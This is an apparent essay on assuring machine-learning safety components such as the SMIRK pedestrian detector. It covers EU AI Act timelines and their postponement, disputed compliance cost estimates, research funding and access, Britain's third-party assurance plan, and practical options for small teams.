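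This is an improvement because an auditor can ask how the developer chose its test pedestrians, but it requires auditors who know what to ask. The rules also apply only to systems that drive the car themselves, so a driver-assistance function like SMIRK would still face mainly the prescribed tests.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies across industries. If EU law already requires an outside body to assess a product, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it. The Act as adopted defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An ML component that triggers an emergency stop plainly meets this definition.

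Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and allow effective human oversight. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Much of this overlaps with a good safety case. But the Act doesn't specify how accurate a detector must be, because no single figure would suit both a lift and an X-ray machine.

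Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that the EU's AI Act leaves out. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce these standards by April 2025. The committees missed that deadline, which left companies with legal duties but no agreed way to fulfil them.

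The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (A&O Shearman, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment has applied since 27 July and moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

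The Act's annexes determine which date matters for a product:

| Use of the AI component | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Safety of road traffic management or of water, gas, heating or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a medical device or lift that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a car, train or aircraft | Through the rules for that industry, not directly |

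The bottom row shows why EASA is writing AI rules. The Act leaves aircraft to aviation law but requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account in that law, and EASA made its 2025 proposal in response. If SMIRK were sold, it would similarly come under vehicle-approval law, so neither date would apply directly to its maker.

Makers of factory machines face an earlier date, 20 January 2027, when the EU's new Machinery Regulation starts to apply. It requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer might argue that a frozen model doesn't evolve, but it should get the assessor's view before it designs the machine.

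### Whether the postponement was right

The case for delay is mostly practical. Without harmonised standards, each company would have had to decide for itself what evidence to produce and hope that an assessor accepted it, and small companies would have found this hardest. Some would have bought documentation that the eventual standards made useless. Delay also adds only limited risk for medical devices and lifts, because the existing product laws still apply. An X-ray system, for example, must still be assessed before a hospital can buy it, even though the AI duties start later.

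Opponents can answer that companies had known the dates since 2024, and that delaying them rewards the companies that prepared least. Delay also puts less pressure on committees to finish their work. The argument from existing law is weaker for AI that helps run an electricity grid or a traffic system, because such AI may not face a comparable product assessment.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. As well as giving companies time, a longer delay therefore lets them launch more systems that can stay exempt as long as their design stays much the same. This creates a bad incentive for ML components. If a hospital's patients or scanners change, the manufacturer ought to retrain the model, but it may hesitate if retraining would count as a significant design change and bring the whole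 system under the Act.

On balance, the delay is defensible for products that already need outside assessment and harder to justify for infrastructure. Either way, a developer gains little by waiting until 2027 to start preparing. Records of where the data came from, who labelled it and which model produced which result are easy to keep during development but often impossible to reconstruct later. EASA, the FAA and the Act all call for some version of these records.

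## Money, computing power and expertise outside large companies

A large carmaker can spread the cost of records, tests and assessments over a million cars, while a company with 50 employees has to do much of the same work for a single product. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it acknowledged in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) that small firms with high-risk applications "would have to bear similar costs as large companies".

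### What the evidence costs

Companies rarely publish what they spend on assurance, but engineers can estimate some of the costs from the work involved. SMIRK's developers could generate labels cheaply because the simulator already had each pedestrian's position. If they had used photographs of real roads, and a person needed 30 seconds to draw the boxes in each, labelling the 208,884 images in the final test alone would have taken about 1,740 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. Having a second person label the same images to measure the error rate would have taken another year of work.

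Independent test cases cost more to collect than images. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, a team needs about 3,000 separate encounters without a miss. If staging each one on a test track takes ten minutes, the team needs a driver, a car and a dummy for 500 hours. Once developers have used those cases to fix the detector, they need new ones to test it again. Simulated encounters are much cheaper, and simulators such as CARLA are free, but someone still has to build the scenes and collect enough real driving data to check them against.

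Specialist staff are a continuing cost. Britain's AI assurance industry employs over 12,000 people and added over £1 billion in value in 2024, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an article by the technology trade association techUK. That is a little over £80,000 per worker. The figure covers wages and profits but not computers or travel, so a customer should expect to pay at least that much for a year of one specialist's time.

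The European Commission estimated that an assessor costs €1,000 to €2,000 a day when auditing a company's quality management system, its written procedures for controlling development, testing and corrections. At that rate, seven days of an assessor's work on a safety case would cost €7,000 to €14,000. A company that sells in several countries may pay for some of this work twice.

The standards themselves are cheap by comparison. ISO's 73-page guidance document TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), costs €192 before VAT from an Irish online shop. A team will need several such documents and their later editions. The price won't stop a manufacturer, but it discourages students and other outsiders from consulting the documents a manufacturer claims to have followed.

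### The disputed cost of EU conformity

The best-known cost estimates for small firms are predictions from the 2021 debate over the draft AI Act. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), the research institute CEPS, which had led the cost study for the Commission, summarised its figures in reply to a policy paper from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller's press release for that paper, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gives the paper's main figures. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article in The Parliament Magazine that is critical of the Act, gives a later and higher estimate.

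| Source | Estimate | Which firm it describes |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €6,000–7,000 to comply and €3,000–7,500 to verify, per application | One that already has a quality system |
| CEPS | €193,000–330,000 to set up a quality system, then €71,400 a year | One that has no quality system |
| Mueller | Up to €400,000 | A "typical" small or mid-sized firm |
| The Parliament Magazine | €320,000–600,000 at first, then up to €150,000 a year | One with 50 workers |

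Most of the gap between the first three rows comes from the cost of a quality system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality system. CEPS suspects that Mueller simply added €330,000 and €71,400. The sum is a fair worst-case estimate of first-year costs for a firm that starts with nothing, but it is too high for a typical firm. A medical-device maker should already have a quality system, but a start-up founded by ML researchers may not.

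CEPS makes a stronger case about the €31 billion estimate. The estimate seems to apply a 17 percent compliance cost to all spending on AI, although the Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study took to be 10 percent of the total. Correcting this alone reduces the estimate to a tenth of its size. The Commission's own estimate was between €100 million and €500 million by 2025.

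But the official estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per application is also doubtful for a safety function. The Commission put the cost of compliance at up to 4 or 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI, which implies that the average system costs roughly €120,000 to €175,000. SMIRK's safety argument needed 34 items of evidence, and €7,000 buys three to seven days of an auditor's time. The Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, initially gave the whole impact assessment a negative opinion. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, add that the Commission and the CEPS study count different costs, so their figures should not be combined.

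These estimates also assumed that companies would have harmonised standards to follow. In November 2025 the European Commission admitted that missing standards and delays in appointing assessment bodies could raise costs significantly. It proposed simpler documentation for smaller firms, which it expected to save them €225 million a year, according to eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155b in savings*. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates for the wider package "overly simplistic and one-sided". A small company would do better to budget from an assessor's quote than from any of these figures.

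### Who can do independent research

A university can afford the computing power to study a component as small as SMIRK's detector. The winner of the 2026 verification competition ran on a computer with one graphics card, and two researchers built the runner-up in two months.

Outsiders rarely have the computing power to retrain a large model to find out what caused a fault. The UK Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money in start-ups, offers them up to 1 million GPU hours, equivalent to running 114 graphics processors for a year. That is about 3 percent of the roughly 31 million GPU hours Meta reported using to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Outsiders can still do useful work by testing finished models, which takes far less computing power than training them.

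Academic grants can be very small. RAI UK (2026), a British research programme on responsible AI, announced in January that 11 projects would share nearly £200,000, or about £18,000 each. That is enough for a few months of one researcher's time. The Sovereign AI Fund's smallest investment in a single start-up is £1 million, about five times the total for all 11 projects.

Companies also have far more data. Waymo's taxis record millions of miles a week, which no university can match. A National Academies committee found that the few public data sets for safety-critical uses cover very few applications. It wants new ones that divide a task into scenarios, with each scenario labeled by how severe the harm could be. Researchers could then train a model to reduce risk instead of the number of errors.

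Even governments depend on the owners of models for access to them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release but has no legal power to demand them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed only after 17 days. The institute pays less than private companies but has still recruited leading specialists. A university researcher who asks to examine a carmaker's detector has much less influence than a national institute.

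### Public and charitable programmes

The longest-running British effort is at the University of York. Its first programme ran from 2018 to 2023 on £12 million from the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The programme funded 26 demonstrator projects around the world and produced AMLAS, the guidance that SMIRK's developers followed. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* describes a report on what the projects achieved, but the York centre wrote that report, so it is not an independent evaluation.

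When the first programme's funding ended, the same two partners continued the work. The University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* announced the successor in April 2024. The first programme had also won public money for a doctoral centre in safe AI, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*. DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* reports two further PhD studentships from DNV, which certifies ships. The programme produced practical guidance for about £2 million a year, which seems good value, but its survival depended heavily on one charity renewing its support.

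In 2023, the US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Open Philanthropy, which also funded the National Academies' study, contributed to the programme. The money paid for new research methods, whereas York also worked on turning methods into instructions that an engineer could follow.

Germany relied more on consortia. KI Absicherung, a project with a budget of about €41 million, brought carmakers, suppliers and research institutes together from 2019 to 2022 to work out how to argue that a learned pedestrian detector is safe. Near the project's end, companies including Bosch, Siemens, Volkswagen and ZF helped to draft the *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications*, which researchers submitted to the federal research ministry in December 2021. The roadmap proposed a joint research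 centre and stated that no federal funding scheme brought industry and leading academics together closely enough. SafeTRANS, a German network for transport safety, published it in 2023, when the centre was still only a plan.

### Britain's plan for independent assurance

Britain has tried to build up the firms that check other companies' AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out its plan in September 2025. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 firms in the assurance market, though independent providers are a fairly small part of it. techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the four barriers that DSIT identified and its remedies. The last column draws mainly on techUK's *One year on* (2026):

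| Barrier | Remedy | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can't tell how good an assurance firm is | A consortium to write a code of ethics and later design certification | Code in preparation, no professional body |
| Few people combine technical, legal and industry knowledge | A framework of skills | In preparation |
| Developers don't share enough information | A map of what assurers need to see | In preparation |
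| Too little work on new testing methods | An £11 million innovation fund | Opening for applications |

The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after DSIT published the plan. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* explains that DSIT convened it for an initial period of one year and that its members include Britain's standards and accreditation bodies. The fund is also late. MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) reported that applications would open in the spring.

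Most of the £11 million innovation fund may already be committed. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), an official notice, records a contract worth £10.5 million before VAT with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), awarded without competitive tender, to run a new centre from April 2026 to March 2030. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the fund. If the fund pays for the contract, only about £500,000 is left for other applicants, unless NPL passes on some of its share. The programme for NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, an event planned for 10 November, listed news of "future funding and support opportunities".

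Giving the money to a measurement laboratory makes sense, because assurance firms can't compare results until they agree on what to measure and how to state the uncertainty. But £2.6 million a year is little for a centre meant to serve the whole economy. In September the centre was still asking for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

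The growth forecasts behind the plan deserve little weight. DSIT expects the market to grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give nearly £20 billion by 2030, and techUK's director of technology speaks of sixfold growth in a decade, which would bring the market to about £6 billion.

A maker of brakes or industrial robots may also gain less from the plan than the size of the market suggests, because the consortium will probably begin professional certification with AI auditors. These auditors check governance, law and social effects as well as technical compliance, and may never have read a hazard analysis. The plan would help safety engineering more if the skills framework included a separate path for people who assess physical machines.

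### Whether money is the bottleneck

Researchers and assurance firms often ask for more funding, with some justification. Imperial College London lists a lack of long-term funding among the limits on the supply of AI assurance in defence and security, along with skills gaps, unclear regulatory guidance, and developers who know much more about their systems than assurers do. It also lists problems on the customers' side that larger research grants would not solve: slow procurement and confusion about what assurance firms offer.

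Access to information is a separate problem, because a developer can withhold information even from a well-funded assessor. The test engineer in Heyn and colleagues' study worked for a company that was buying the component, but the supplier still refused to explain the component's errors. DSIT found that firms worry about confidentiality and don't know which information an assessor needs. A secure environment could help by letting the assessor test the model without taking it away. The assessor could then measure the miss rate, but would still need the labelling instructions and training records to judge why the misses occur.

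The strongest evidence that methods are missing comes from the companies with the most money. Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen own their data and can inspect their models, but still asked for basic research. Their roadmap lists eight groups of open problems, each with roughly five to ten questions, such as how to show that a database contains everything relevant to a driving function. The National Academies reached a similar conclusion about testing, verification and uncertainty.

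Which of the three shortages matters most depends on the safety target and on who is doing the work. SMIRK's team could have bought a larger catalogue of figures, and would then probably have found the problem with the construction worker before the final test. But it could not have bought a proof that the detector finds pedestrians. For modest safety targets, the main limit is often money and data. For the highest integrity levels it is missing methods, and for an outside assessor it is lack of access. Funding can help produce methods, as York showed with AMLAS, but that took three years and did not solve the statistical problem of very low failure rates.

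### What a small team can do

Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) saves the most work. Suppose a robot's operating conditions have ten properties, each with four possible values. If a company uses the robot only indoors, on one type of floor, under fixed lighting and at one speed, four of these no longer vary, which cuts the number of combinations from about a million to 4,096. The company then has to make sure the robot stops when a lamp fails or somebody takes it outside, but a light sensor and a locked door are much easier to assess than a neural network.

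Shared data sets reduce the cost of training if their labels suit the hazard analysis. The German roadmap gives the example of a database that labels people only as pedestrians. A system trained on it might predict that a child chasing a ball will look before crossing, as an adult would. A team should also keep its own final test set, since developers can tune their models to a public one. Grants for building data sets exist, but small firms can't rely on getting them. Innovate UK warns applicants to its *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* competition that they may have only a 10 percent chance of success.

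Free tools cover more of the work each year. AMLAS sets out the order of the safety argument, and the Alan Turing Institute offers open-source software for writing and sharing assurance cases. Teams with small neural networks can use academic verifiers. Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open testing framework, is useful mainly to teams building on a language model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Inspect could significantly lower costs for new assurance firms if the government keeps supporting it.

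Regulators also offer sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision before full approval. The EU plans one for the whole union in 2028, and the Turing Institute is building a test environment for AI in air traffic control. A sandbox is most useful for learning what evidence a regulator will want, but the company still has to collect it. A team that can't wait could pay an assessor for two days (€2,000 to €4,000 at the Commission's rate) to comment on the ODD and test plan before the team labels any images.

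A small company should also ask whether the safety function needs ML. To protect a worker's hand at a press, a factory can install a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when anything interrupts one. Assessors have long experience with these devices, and the manufacturer supplies the failure rate. The factory can then use a camera network for something less critical, such as spotting badly placed parts, as long as the network can't override the curtain. A pedestrian detector is harder to replace because a light curtain can't tell a person from a cone. A small company that needs such a detector would usually do better to buy it from a supplier that agrees in the contract to show its test records.
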